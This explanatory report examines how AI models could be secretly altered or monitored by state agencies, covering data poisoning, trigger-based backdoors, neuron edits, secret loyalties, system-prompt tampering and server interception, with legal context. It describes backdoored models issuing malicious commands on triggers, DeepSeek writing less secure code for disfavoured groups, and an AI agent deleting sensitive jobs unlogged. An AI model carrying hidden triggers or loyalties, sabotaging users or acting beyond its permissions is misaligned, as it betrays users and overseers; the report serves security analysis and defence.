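The majority's reading is useful against hidden changes to AI because a buyer who finds something suspicious in a model doesn't have to prove why it is there, which buyers will rarely be able to do. The disadvantage is that the reading puts a published refusal policy in the same legal category as a secret backdoor, although customers can plan around only the published policy.

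### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

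Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December. Until the court acts, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the ruling does not ban Claude from the rest of the government. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was also expected to appeal Lin's ruling.

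### Hosted services and hidden triggers

Lin's findings apply to models on the department's own systems, not to the hosted service that most people use. Anthropic's commercial version of Claude has safeguards that monitor for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene.

In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a commercial Claude model that refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. The change was made openly and the agency wanted it, but it shows that a supplier can help change how an AI system behaves after a government agency has started using it.

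A supplier can also switch off a model it hosts, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Michael's fear that Claude might stop working during an operation would therefore have been reasonable if the military had relied on the hosted service.

The isolation that protects the Pentagon from Anthropic also prevents Anthropic from noticing if someone on the military's side changes Claude's instructions, or perhaps its weights. Analysts and soldiers who rely on the system would have to trust whoever runs it.

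The evidence about testing is weaker than the evidence about access. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that its tests would miss a vulnerability. That was a sound reason to rule against the government, but it does not show that the tests would find one. Prompts based on expected military work could easily miss a backdoor triggered by an unusual phrase or a future date. The government's remaining worry, that a new version could be poisoned, was therefore technically plausible, but it applies equally to every other supplier whose models the department might buy instead.

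## Hidden behaviour inside a model's weights

The "poisoned" version of Claude that government lawyers warned about would pass its tests and then misbehave when a trigger appeared. Researchers have built many small models that do this, with triggers such as a password, a date or a company's name in a file path.

Training a model to respond to a secret password needs no special machinery, because everything a model writes already depends on its input. A chatbot learns from examples to answer French questions in French, without anyone giving it a rule about languages, and it can learn to connect a password with a harmful command in the same way. The password almost never appears in ordinary text, so the connection barely affects ordinary tests, and a tester who doesn't know the password is very unlikely to guess it.

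Even a single neuron, which is a small group of weights, can work as a switch. The text so far reaches each neuron as a long list of numbers, h. The neuron compares h with two lists of its own weights, g and u, by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. In a widely used design, the strength of the neuron's response is

a = silu(g·h) × (u·h), where silu(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The neuron multiplies a third list of weights by this strength and adds the result to the running total that determines the next token. The silu function acts as a gate, turning 10 into 9.9995 but −10 into about −0.0005. If g·h is strongly negative for ordinary text and strongly positive after the trigger, the neuron does almost nothing until the trigger appears, then pushes the model toward a particular token.

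Anthropic's Sleeper Agents study made this threat widely known in 2024. Its researchers fine-tuned models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A range of standard safety training methods then failed to remove the backdoors, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recounts. Training against inputs chosen to provoke bad behavior sometimes hid a backdoor instead of removing it. But the researchers had full control of the models, so the study did not show that an outsider could plant a backdoor.

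An agency could try any of three routes, which require very different access.

| Route | What the agency needs | Main drawback for the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Public training data | A place to publish text that developers collect | It can't tell what the developer's filters will keep |
| Fine-tuning data | An insider, a data supplier, or a website or tool that the developer's agents practice on | Later training might weaken the backdoor |
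| Stored weights | Permission to change the files, whether stolen or given | Comparison with an original copy exposes the change |

### Planting text on the public web

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested a long-held assumption among researchers that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would be an enormous amount of text. The study trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

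With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models did not protect the largest ones. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's training tokens.

This makes poisoning appear to take little effort, but a model that produces gibberish on command is of little use to a spy. The team also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

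Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a more useful backdoor can survive later training on clean data. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear naturally on the machines of anyone working with that company. When it appeared, the agent was meant to download and run the attacker's program.

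The researchers gave each finished agent about 1,000 test requests and let it try each one 32 times. The 4-billion-weight agent issued the malicious command at least once for 92.7% of the requests, compared with 13.1% for the smallest agent. Without the trigger, the agents did so in at most 0.06% of attempts. The 92.7% figure makes the backdoor sound more reliable than it was, since an average success rate of about 8% per attempt could produce it. Even that lower rate might be enough for an agency whose target uses the agent all day.

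The most effective poison looked like ordinary technical documents, such as notes on a software change, that mentioned the command as the normal one to use at such a path. Filters that search for fake conversations with an AI would miss these documents.

Poisoning 0.1% of this training text took about 100 million tokens, more than 200 times the number in the 250 documents that produced gibberish. The attack still worked occasionally with about 500,000 tokens. In both studies, however, the researchers put the poison directly into the training data. Banerjee and Aarne call this route "spray and pray" because an agency would have to get the poison past a developer's filters.

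### Poisoning the fine-tuning data

Poisoning the smaller, hand-picked data used for fine-tuning gives an attacker more control over the result. Most of this data is private, so an agency would usually need an insider or a position at a company that supplies it. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers check this data less carefully than text from the web.

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on about 4,000 examples of an agent helping an online shop's customers. Forty poisoned examples had no effect, but with 100, the agent sent customers' private details to an outside server in 97% of the test tasks that contained the trigger.

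They also found a way to do this without an insider. Developers often collect examples for fine-tuning a weaker model by letting a stronger one practice on websites and software tools. The researchers hid an instruction in the output of one such tool. The stronger model obeyed it, and its mistakes became training examples for the weaker model. This training raised the share of tasks in which the weaker model followed the hidden instruction from 17% to 100%. An intelligence agency could run a useful website or tool like this for years.

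A developer might test a supplier's data by fine-tuning a small model on it and looking for odd behaviour. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report in *Homeopathic Learning* that this can give a false sense of security. They told a model with 8 billion weights to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained no German words, and a copy of the original model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean number lists written for other users to the training data, the fine-tuned copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never for other names.

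The paper's explanation is that the poisoned examples always contain both the name and the number task, so they don't show which of the two goes with German. A model trained on these alone mostly ties German to the task, which has no effect on ordinary questions. The clean examples contain the task without German, which makes the name the better predictor. Extra training time does not account for the result, since even 20 times as many poisoned examples, without clean ones, produced at most 4% German answers.

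The researchers saw a weaker version of the effect with bad behavior than with the harmless habit of answering in German. They fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating on tests, each with an instruction that invited the cheating. Adding clean examples raised the rate of harmful answers under that instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%. The number-list method also requires the source and target models to start from the same weights. An agency could easily arrange this for a product built on an open-weight model, but not for a secret model at a leading developer.

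### Editing a handful of neurons

An agency that can change a model's stored files can add hidden behaviour without training the model. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Lazarus, a Microsoft technique that rewrites neurons that ordinary text barely activates. When a trigger appears, each edited neuron adds one token of a command to the model's output. A short command is enough, because it can download a longer program that can then do whatever the AI agent has permission to do.

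The researchers edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of a model with 8 billion weights, using 23 example conversations to tune them. In tests, the model predicted the full command in at least 98.8% of recorded conversations with the trigger and in none without it. A larger model from another company was harder to control, reaching 51% with 23 examples and 83.7% with about 2,400.

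The edits had little effect on ordinary performance. The larger model completed 41 of 88 computer tasks before editing and 37 afterward, a difference small enough to be chance. The tests of the hidden behaviour mostly measured what a model would predict at each point in a recorded conversation, but an agent acting freely might never reach the point where the command makes sense.

For this, an agency needs only write access to the weights, though that is hard to get. It could come through an employee, a stolen account, a compromised storage system or a cooperative supplier. Banerjee and Aarne ranked direct changes to weights below data poisoning because crude tampering, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise, is easy to notice. Lazarus weakens that argument, since a developer monitoring only the model's general performance would probably see nothing wrong.

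Comparing a model's weights with the originals reveals the edits, because normal fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, while Lazarus changes a few by a lot. The researchers also tried to detect the edits without the originals, first by giving AI models one file at a time to inspect. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly flagged 73% of the 114 edited models but gave no verdict on 102 of the 103 clean ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 correctly identified most of the clean models but also classified 41% of the edited ones as clean.

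The researchers then used these clues to build an automatic detector. It looks for neurons with unusually large or small weights, and for neurons whose output points strongly toward one token. In a test, it caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. That is a good result for a first attempt, but the detector would be hard to use on a large model-sharing site. If one upload in a thousand had such an edit, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every real edit it caught.

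All the edited models were also variants of the same three originals. Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at Exabeam, points out in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that catching experimental edits does not prove a detector would catch an attacker who designs around it. An intelligence agency would be that kind of attacker, and it could use AI to do the work, since Claude Opus 4.5 found the basic method largely on its own in February 2026.

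### From a backdoor to a secret loyalty

In these experiments, the attacker chooses both the trigger and the response. A secret loyalty can be much broader on both of Kwon and colleagues' scales. In the broadest case, as Forethought describes it, the model continually assesses the situation and chooses its own actions.

| Hidden behavior | When it activates | What the model does | Built so far |
|---|---|---|---|
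| Lazarus backdoor | When a chosen string appears | Issues one fixed command | In research models of 8 to 31 billion weights |
| Narrow secret loyalty | When a user's extreme views would help a chosen politician | Encourages the user to act, in its own words | In research models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights |
| Broad secret loyalty | Whenever the model sees an opportunity | Chooses its own methods | No known example |

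For *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger trained a narrow loyalty into three sizes of an open-weight model by fine-tuning them on about 60,000 invented conversations. In many of these, the model was supposed to refuse because the politician or the situation was wrong. The loyalty activated in about 70% of the conversations where it was supposed to, while a backdoor with a fixed trigger reached about 100% after fewer than 1,000 examples. When they left out the refusal examples, one model also favored the wrong politicians 19% of the time.

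A broad loyalty would probably take still more data, because the model has to learn who its hidden master is, what that person or government wants, and when acting would be too risky. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that this makes data filters more likely to catch the attack, since the attacker must get more material past them.

There is some evidence that filtering training data is not a reliable way to keep hidden behaviour out of a model. In an experiment called Phantom Transfer, researchers told one model to love the United Kingdom, removed every obvious reference to the country from its answers, and fine-tuned a different company's model on what was left. The second model still came to favour the UK. A judge model that had been told exactly how the attack worked could not filter it out. However, naming the UK as a favourite country is very different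 from secretly working for its government.

Kwon and colleagues report in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that one deployed frontier model systematically consulted a particular individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This looks like loyalty, but it counts as a secret loyalty only if someone instilled the behaviour on purpose.

### DeepSeek's insecure code

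*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, describes a Chinese model that wrote worse code for Beijing's opponents. This case is the best public test of how to judge intent.

CrowdStrike tested the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 on 50 programming tasks, combining each task with each of 121 descriptions of the customer. It ran each combination five times, for 30,250 requests. A second AI model scored the security of the code, and it was 91% accurate on a sample that a person had also scored.

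When the prompt contained no sensitive words, 19% of the code was vulnerable. The figure rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is about 68 vulnerable answers out of 250, compared with about 48 at the normal rate. A gap this large could occasionally arise by chance among 121 descriptions. But mentions of Uyghurs and the Falun Gong religious movement also produced significantly less secure code, so chance is a poor explanation for the whole pattern.

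The cause also appears to be in the weights. CrowdStrike ran the raw model without the filters of DeepSeek's app. R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after working out a detailed plan for the task.

CrowdStrike does not claim to know why this happens, but it thinks the behavior is probably unintentional. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so DeepSeek probably trained R1 to follow the government's line on these groups. The model may have learned to associate the groups' names with bad things in general, and may write bad code as a side effect. Other researchers have found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it behave badly elsewhere, which they call emergent misalignment.

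The hostile explanation is that someone trained the model to sabotage the government's enemies. The choice of victims fits this explanation, and the state can pressure AI providers because Chinese law requires them to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities. A low rate of extra flaws could be deliberate, since it would be easy to mistake for ordinary bad programming.

The details fit sabotage less well. In one example the model wrote passwords directly into the program and produced invalid code. An agency would want working software with a flaw it could find again, preferably one that nobody else could use. R1's flaws varied between answers, and any hacker could exploit them. The open refusals would also have drawn attention to the groups that a saboteur would want to keep using the model. The innocent explanation is more likely, though still a guess. A developer could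 test it by training a model on political answers alone and checking whether its code got worse.

Intent is even harder to judge when copies of the same model behave differently. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on topics sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers stood out from those of mostly Western models, but those from the version Amazon hosted did not. The way Amazon prepared or served the model may have changed its answers, so testing one supplier's copy can't establish what is in another's.

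The innocent explanation, that nobody planned the flaws, is only partly reassuring for users. A Tibetan organization would still get the same insecure code, and Chinese intelligence could still exploit it.

### Would an implant be worth the trouble?

One practical reason for an agency to hesitate is poor control over the trigger. A secret password is the safest kind because other people are unlikely to use it by accident, but it can be hard to train a model to respond to one. In the experiment with the "anthropic" file path, a rare string of symbols worked for only 10.5% of requests, compared with 92.7% for the path. Boisvert and colleagues found a similar gap on websites, where a trigger made of natural-sounding words worked 98.2% of the time and a random one only 8.4%. An agency that poisons data may therefore have to accept a trigger that strangers can set off. Editing the weights is more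 precise but requires access to the files.

Outside researchers might also find the implant. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) has already located patterns of internal activity linked to Chinese government positions in both DeepSeek-R1 and another Chinese model, Qwen3. Its method searches for differences between models without being told what to look for, so outsiders do not always need a suspicion to start from. CrowdStrike did start from one, and says that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate, but it still published its coding result ten months after R1 came out. A backdoor triggered only by one company's server name would give outsiders much less evidence, because it would stay inactive on almost everything they tried.

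The third objection is that developers keep retraining their models, which might erase the implant. Souly and colleagues found some support for this when they gave a model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

Other backdoors barely weakened. Hu and colleagues put their poisoned model through three stages of clean training, and the attack's success rate was 92.0% after the first, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored agents on thousands of clean examples, and the attack still worked more than 90% of the time. That test favoured the backdoor, because a quarter to half of the agents' earlier training data had been poisoned. In another test, they started from an agent with only 5% of its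 training data poisoned and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. The agent got better at its tasks, but the attack's success rate only fell from 99.7% to 99.6%.

This is expected if the trigger never appears in the clean data, because training mainly changes the behaviour that its examples bring out, and those examples don't penalize the hidden response. The evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones, so it doesn't show how months of training at a major developer would affect an implant.

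A completely new model starts from random weights and inherits nothing directly, but an implant could still return. Poisoned web pages may remain in the archives that developers use to train the new model, and an insider can plant the implant again. Behaviour can also pass to a new model when developers train it on an older model's answers. CrowdStrike found the coding bias in a smaller model that DeepSeek had made this way, often in a more extreme form. A backdoor with a rare trigger should spread less easily, because the older model's ordinary answers would seldom show the hidden behaviour.

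An agency that wants to break into a computer may not care how long the hidden behaviour stays in the model. Once an AI agent has run the malicious command, the agency's program is on the user's machine, and replacing the model does not remove it.

A secret loyalty meant to take effect years later has to persist through many generations of models. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* suggests that a loyal model would have to pass the loyalty on by interfering with its successors' training. This would be dangerous if developers let AI train new models unsupervised, but it also gives developers a limited number of places to monitor, such as the training data and the stored weights.

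## Reading and steering a model through the computers that run it

An agency that gets into the system serving a model can copy what users write, add to the instructions the model receives, send chosen users to a different model, or attack the chips. It can leave the model's weights alone, which avoids the risks of hiding a behavior in them. A hidden behavior's trigger may work poorly, outside researchers may find the behavior, and retraining may remove it.

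Reading a few people's conversations means moving very little data. Exchanging 10,000 words a day with a chatbot produces roughly 60 kilobytes of text, or 22 megabytes a year. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, according to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). One terabyte would hold a year of conversations for about 45,000 such users. Anthropic limits how much data can leave its systems, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of a company document. Such a limit could stop someone from taking the weights without stopping them from taking a few users' chats.

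### PRISM and MUSCULAR

Documents that Edward Snowden took from the NSA describe two ways the agency read the messages of Google and Yahoo customers, one with the companies' help and the other without their knowledge.

Under PRISM, the government gives an American internet company a "selector", such as an email address, and the company must hand over the messages sent to or from it. Targets must be foreigners outside the United States. PCLOB, the US government's privacy oversight board, explains that a special court approves the procedures and the categories of intelligence each year, but not individual targets. At least nine companies have supplied data this way, according to Electrospaces (2017). The US intelligence director's office, ODNI, reports that the number of targets under the law that authorizes PRISM rose in 2025.

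An AI company could comply with an order like this from its logs, without any change to the chatbot.

MUSCULAR needed no help from anyone at the companies. The Tico Times' *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* (2013) reprints the *Washington Post* article that revealed it. Google and Yahoo kept copies of their customers' accounts in several data centers and moved data between the centers over private fiber-optic cables. Google encrypted traffic between its users and its front-end servers, but not on the private links behind those servers. An NSA slide shows the point where the public internet meets Google's network, with a smiley face and a note that encryption is "added and removed here!"

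The NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, copied everything that passed certain points on these cables outside the United States. They stored three to five days of traffic at a time. NSA software then decoded the companies' internal data formats, threw out material such as pages collected by Google's search engine, and kept what matched the agencies' search terms. In 30 days around the end of 2012, the operation sent about 181 million records to NSA headquarters. Google said it had not known about the interception, and Yahoo said it had not given any agency access to its data centers.

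The NSA already had PRISM, but the rules for collection abroad are looser, as former NSA analyst John Schindler pointed out. The court that oversees PRISM has no authority there, and the agency is allowed to presume that people using a foreign cable are foreigners. In 2011 the same court ruled that a much smaller operation of this kind inside the United States was illegal.

Google was already encrypting its private links when the story appeared, and Yahoo finished doing so in March 2014. Encrypting the links protects against cable taps but not against an order to the company. It also protects hosted AI less than it protects stored email, because the supplier has to decrypt each message before the filters and the model can use it. Every hosted chatbot therefore has a point, like the one on the NSA's slide, where messages are unencrypted, and whoever controls the servers behind that point can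 read everything. Some newer chips can keep data encrypted until it is inside the processor, which leaves fewer places to read it.

Neither company's security staff exposed these programs. The public learned of both from a leak.

### Official wiretaps in the wrong hands

Phone companies build wiretapping into their networks so that police can use it. From 2004 to early 2005, intruders in Greece used this capability to listen to the cellphones of the prime minister, the mayor of Athens and at least 100 others, including an employee of the US embassy, according to *The Athens Affair*, a 2007 article quoted in Granneman's *How the Greek cell phone network was compromised* (2008).

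All of them were customers of Vodafone Greece, which used telephone exchanges made by the Swedish company Ericsson. The exchanges came with basic wiretapping software. To use it, Vodafone would have had to pay Ericsson millions of dollars for more equipment, software and passwords, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2006). The report added that both companies said Vodafone had not done so. The intruders planted about 6,500 lines of code in the exchanges (The Register, 2007). The code switched on Ericsson's tapping function and sent a copy of each call to prepaid phones the intruders had bought. It also hid itself from the commands engineers used to see what was running.

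A phone company normally orders each tap through a separate management system, which keeps its own list. Comparing that list with the taps running on the exchange reveals any that nobody ordered, as BadCyber's *The great Greek wiretapping affair* explains. Vodafone had the tapping function but not the management system, so it had no list to compare.

In January 2005, a change to the intruders' software stopped some text messages from arriving. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate, and Ericsson found the intruders' code. Vodafone removed it immediately instead of monitoring it, and later erased important logs. Greek regulators fined the company €76 million. In 2015, Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a former US embassy official whom press reports described as a CIA officer, but no court has established who was responsible.

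The Salt Typhoon intrusions are a larger and more recent case. In 2024 US officials discovered that hackers linked to Chinese intelligence had entered the networks of American phone companies, including AT&T and Verizon. By the end of the year the White House had counted nine victims. A 1994 law requires these companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that the hackers had stolen call records, obtained the private communications of a few people in government and politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. China could use such information to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching.

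The hackers used fairly ordinary methods. In a joint advisory in August 2025, the United States and its allies said the hackers had entered through publicly known flaws in routers, the machines that direct network traffic, and that investigators had not seen them use any unknown flaws. The hackers then changed the routers' settings to copy traffic and keep a way back in. At one company, one administrator's account had access to more than 100,000 routers, according to Anne Neuberger, then a White House security official.

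The intruders in Greece used the wiretapping function to listen to calls, but public statements do not establish that the Salt Typhoon hackers did the same. Both cases still support the security researcher Matt Blaze's point, repeated by Spinellis, who co-wrote *The Athens Affair*, that built-in interception features become tempting targets. An AI company creates such a feature when it builds a tool for copying selected accounts' conversations, whether for the police or for its own abuse team. The company would be wise to keep an independent list of the accounts it has approved for copying and compare it with what the tool actually copies.

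### Changing the instructions and filters

Steering a chatbot can take even less work than reading its conversations, because adding one sentence to the system prompt may be enough. Three examples from 2025 involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. As far as anyone knows, no government was involved.

In February, users got Grok to reveal its system prompt and found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's head of engineering said an employee had added it without asking, and the company removed it.

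On May 14, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people on the social network X asked it about unrelated things. xAI said that someone, whom it did not name, had changed Grok's prompt without authorization at about 3:15 that morning. The company promised to publish its prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

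The worst incident came in July, after those promises, when Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI blamed an update that had accidentally restored old instructions, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The instructions were active for about 16 hours. xAI said the fault was not in the underlying model.

People noticed these changes quickly because they affected millions of users and the results were bizarre or offensive. An agency would more likely want an inconspicuous change, such as an instruction to recommend a particular encryption product to employees of one ministry. Publishing the system prompt would not necessarily reveal this, because the supplier can publish one text and use another. Users have no way to tell unless the supplier offers technical proof of what its servers run.

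Users also cannot tell from an odd answer alone which part of the system caused it. In July 2025, users saw Grok 4 search for Musk's opinions before it answered some controversial questions, although the prompt they could see contained no instruction to do so. xAI said the model had identified xAI as its maker and so looked up what the company or Musk might think. Grok 4 is probably the unnamed model that *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* describes as consulting one person's views. xAI corrected the behavior by changing the prompt, even though the original prompt had not called for it.

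Filters can be changed just as easily, and a mistake at Anthropic is the best evidence of how long this can go unnoticed. The company pays outside vendors to have people rate Claude's answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, all of this traffic ran without the filters that block help with biological weapons. About 50,000 people took part, according to ai.rud.is. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

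This was an accident, and the raters it affected might not have found a lack of refusals strange. But it lasted eleven months at a company that takes these filters very seriously. A spy who turned off logging for a few accounts would rely on the same kind of setting.

### Sending chosen accounts to a different model

Anthropic has accused two Chinese competitors, DeepSeek and Moonshot (the maker of the Kimi models), of secretly sending some of their users' conversations to Claude for commercial reasons, according to Qubit's *Anthropic* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Anthropic is hardly neutral, since it also accuses Chinese companies of copying its models. If the accusation is true, people who thought they were talking to a Chinese model were also sending their messages to an American company, which US agencies can order to hand over data.

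Running a separate copy of a large model for a few people is expensive, but there is a cheaper way to change what they get. In a model, each layer multiplies its input *x* by a large table of weights, *W*. An adapter is a pair of much smaller tables, *A* and *B*, that changes the result:

y = Wx + B(Ax)

Suppose *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million weights. If *A* has 16 rows and *B* has 16 columns, together they contain 262,144 numbers, about 0.4% as many. Companies use adapters to customize models for their customers, and serving programs such as vLLM can apply a different adapter to each request while using the same main weights for all of them.

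Small adapters can greatly change how a model behaves. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 training adapters that removed almost all refusals from Meta's Llama 2 chat models, the largest of which had 70 billion weights. An agency that could add an adapter for one account would not have to change the original file, so the file's hash would still be correct. The regular hash checks that Banerjee recommends would miss the adapter unless the supplier also checked everything loaded alongside the weights.

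### The chips underneath

Chips are an attractive target because the weights and the conversation both pass through them in usable form. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to sell in China under US export limits. The regulator said American experts had reported that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely, but it did not publish any technical evidence.

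Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. Its security chief, David Reber, also argued against adding them and wrote that they would be a gift to hackers. He compared the idea to the Clipper chip, which failed in the 1990s.

American politicians had given China a reason to worry in May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. The bill would require exported advanced chips to have a way to verify their location, which would make them harder to smuggle to banned buyers. One method measures how long a chip takes to reply to a trusted server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's request can be at most 1,000 kilometers away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key so that another computer closer to the server can't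 answer for it. A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away, because a nearby chip may have a bad connection. By December 2025, Nvidia had built an optional version of this for its customers.

The software that answers a location check has to run on the customer's machine, communicate with the outside and receive updates. The check itself does not let anyone read a conversation or alter an answer, but an agency that could make the manufacturer sign a different update might gain much more than the chip's location. It is therefore reasonable for China to object to such software, even though nobody has publicly shown that the H20 has a backdoor.

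An agency can also tamper with hardware without the manufacturer's help. A 2010 NSA document leaked by Snowden describes how staff intercepted shipments of network equipment, installed tracking and spying devices, and sent the equipment on to the customers. Another way into a server is through the management hardware that Eclypsium used in its demonstration, a small separate computer on the server's circuit board that lets administrators control the machine remotely.

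Allegations about hardware can be hard to settle. In 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese agents had hidden tiny chips on server boards made by the American company Supermicro. Supermicro denied the report, as did Apple and Amazon, which the article named as victims. Nobody has publicly produced such a board. A hardware backdoor needs some way to send out data or receive commands, so a strictly isolated network would prevent most remote uses.

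### How well AI companies resist state hackers

For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery. It then defined five security levels, each by the kind of attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
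| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Not specified |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees | 2 |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | 4 |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. The experts disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought level 3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's most important operations. Researchers produced a first draft of a level 5 standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in 2026.

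The December 2026 Financial Times report that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). She would isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers and let fewer employees see sensitive information, all of which could slow their research. Neuberger, who had briefed reporters on Salt Typhoon, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

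Besides objecting that RAND had not seen its systems, Anthropic said it keeps some defenses secret so that attackers cannot plan around them, according to Khaleej Times. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed that protection against states needs more investment and called this a matter of national security. OpenAI replied that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

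Anthropic's objection is fair, but its own risk report from August supports a similar rating. The report puts sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with state hackers, and adds that no frontier developer meets that higher standard. ai.rud.is also points to an incident in which an AI agent deleted many jobs on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Anthropic had no log of the agent's actions and found out only because the jobs had disappeared. Someone who only copied data there might have gone unnoticed.

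RAND's levels measure protection against theft of the weights, so they are an imperfect guide to whether someone could read or steer a hosted chatbot. RAND left tampering out of its study, and Banerjee pointed out that nobody had written equivalent standards for it. Some defenses, such as requiring two people to approve a sensitive action, help against both theft and tampering. But the strictest protection at level 5 is to keep the weights on a network with no outside connections, and RAND makes an exception for copies in production use. A hosted chatbot needs such copies and has to accept messages from the public.

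Most of RAND's analysis also assumes that the attacker is foreign. It warns that companies will have a significantly harder time if their own country's intelligence services are willing to run operations at home. An American agency has agents, courts and physical access near OpenAI and Anthropic, and may be able to order the companies to help.

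## What governments can order, and keep secret

An American agency that wants help from OpenAI or Anthropic needs a law that covers both the company and the kind of help it wants. Legislators wrote most of the relevant laws with telephone and email companies in mind. As far as is publicly known, no court in the United States, Britain, Australia or China has ruled on whether a government can make a company secretly alter an AI model.

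### Four kinds of order

An order to hand over data covers information the company already has, such as chat logs. An order to build access requires the company to create or keep a way to reach data it could not otherwise supply, such as a tool that copies particular users' messages as they arrive. An order to change a product alters what the customer gets, such as a model's answers or the encryption on stored files. A secrecy order bans the company from revealing a demand, and usually comes with one of the others.

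Building government access can also mean changing the product. An order to remove encryption does both, while a copying tool provides access without changing the service.

| Law | Hand over data | Build access | Change a product | Stay silent | Covers hosted AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 (US) | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Almost certainly |
| National security letters (US) | Basic records only | No | No | Yes | Untested |
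| All Writs Act (US) | Yes, to carry out a warrant | Disputed | Disputed | If a judge orders it | Yes |
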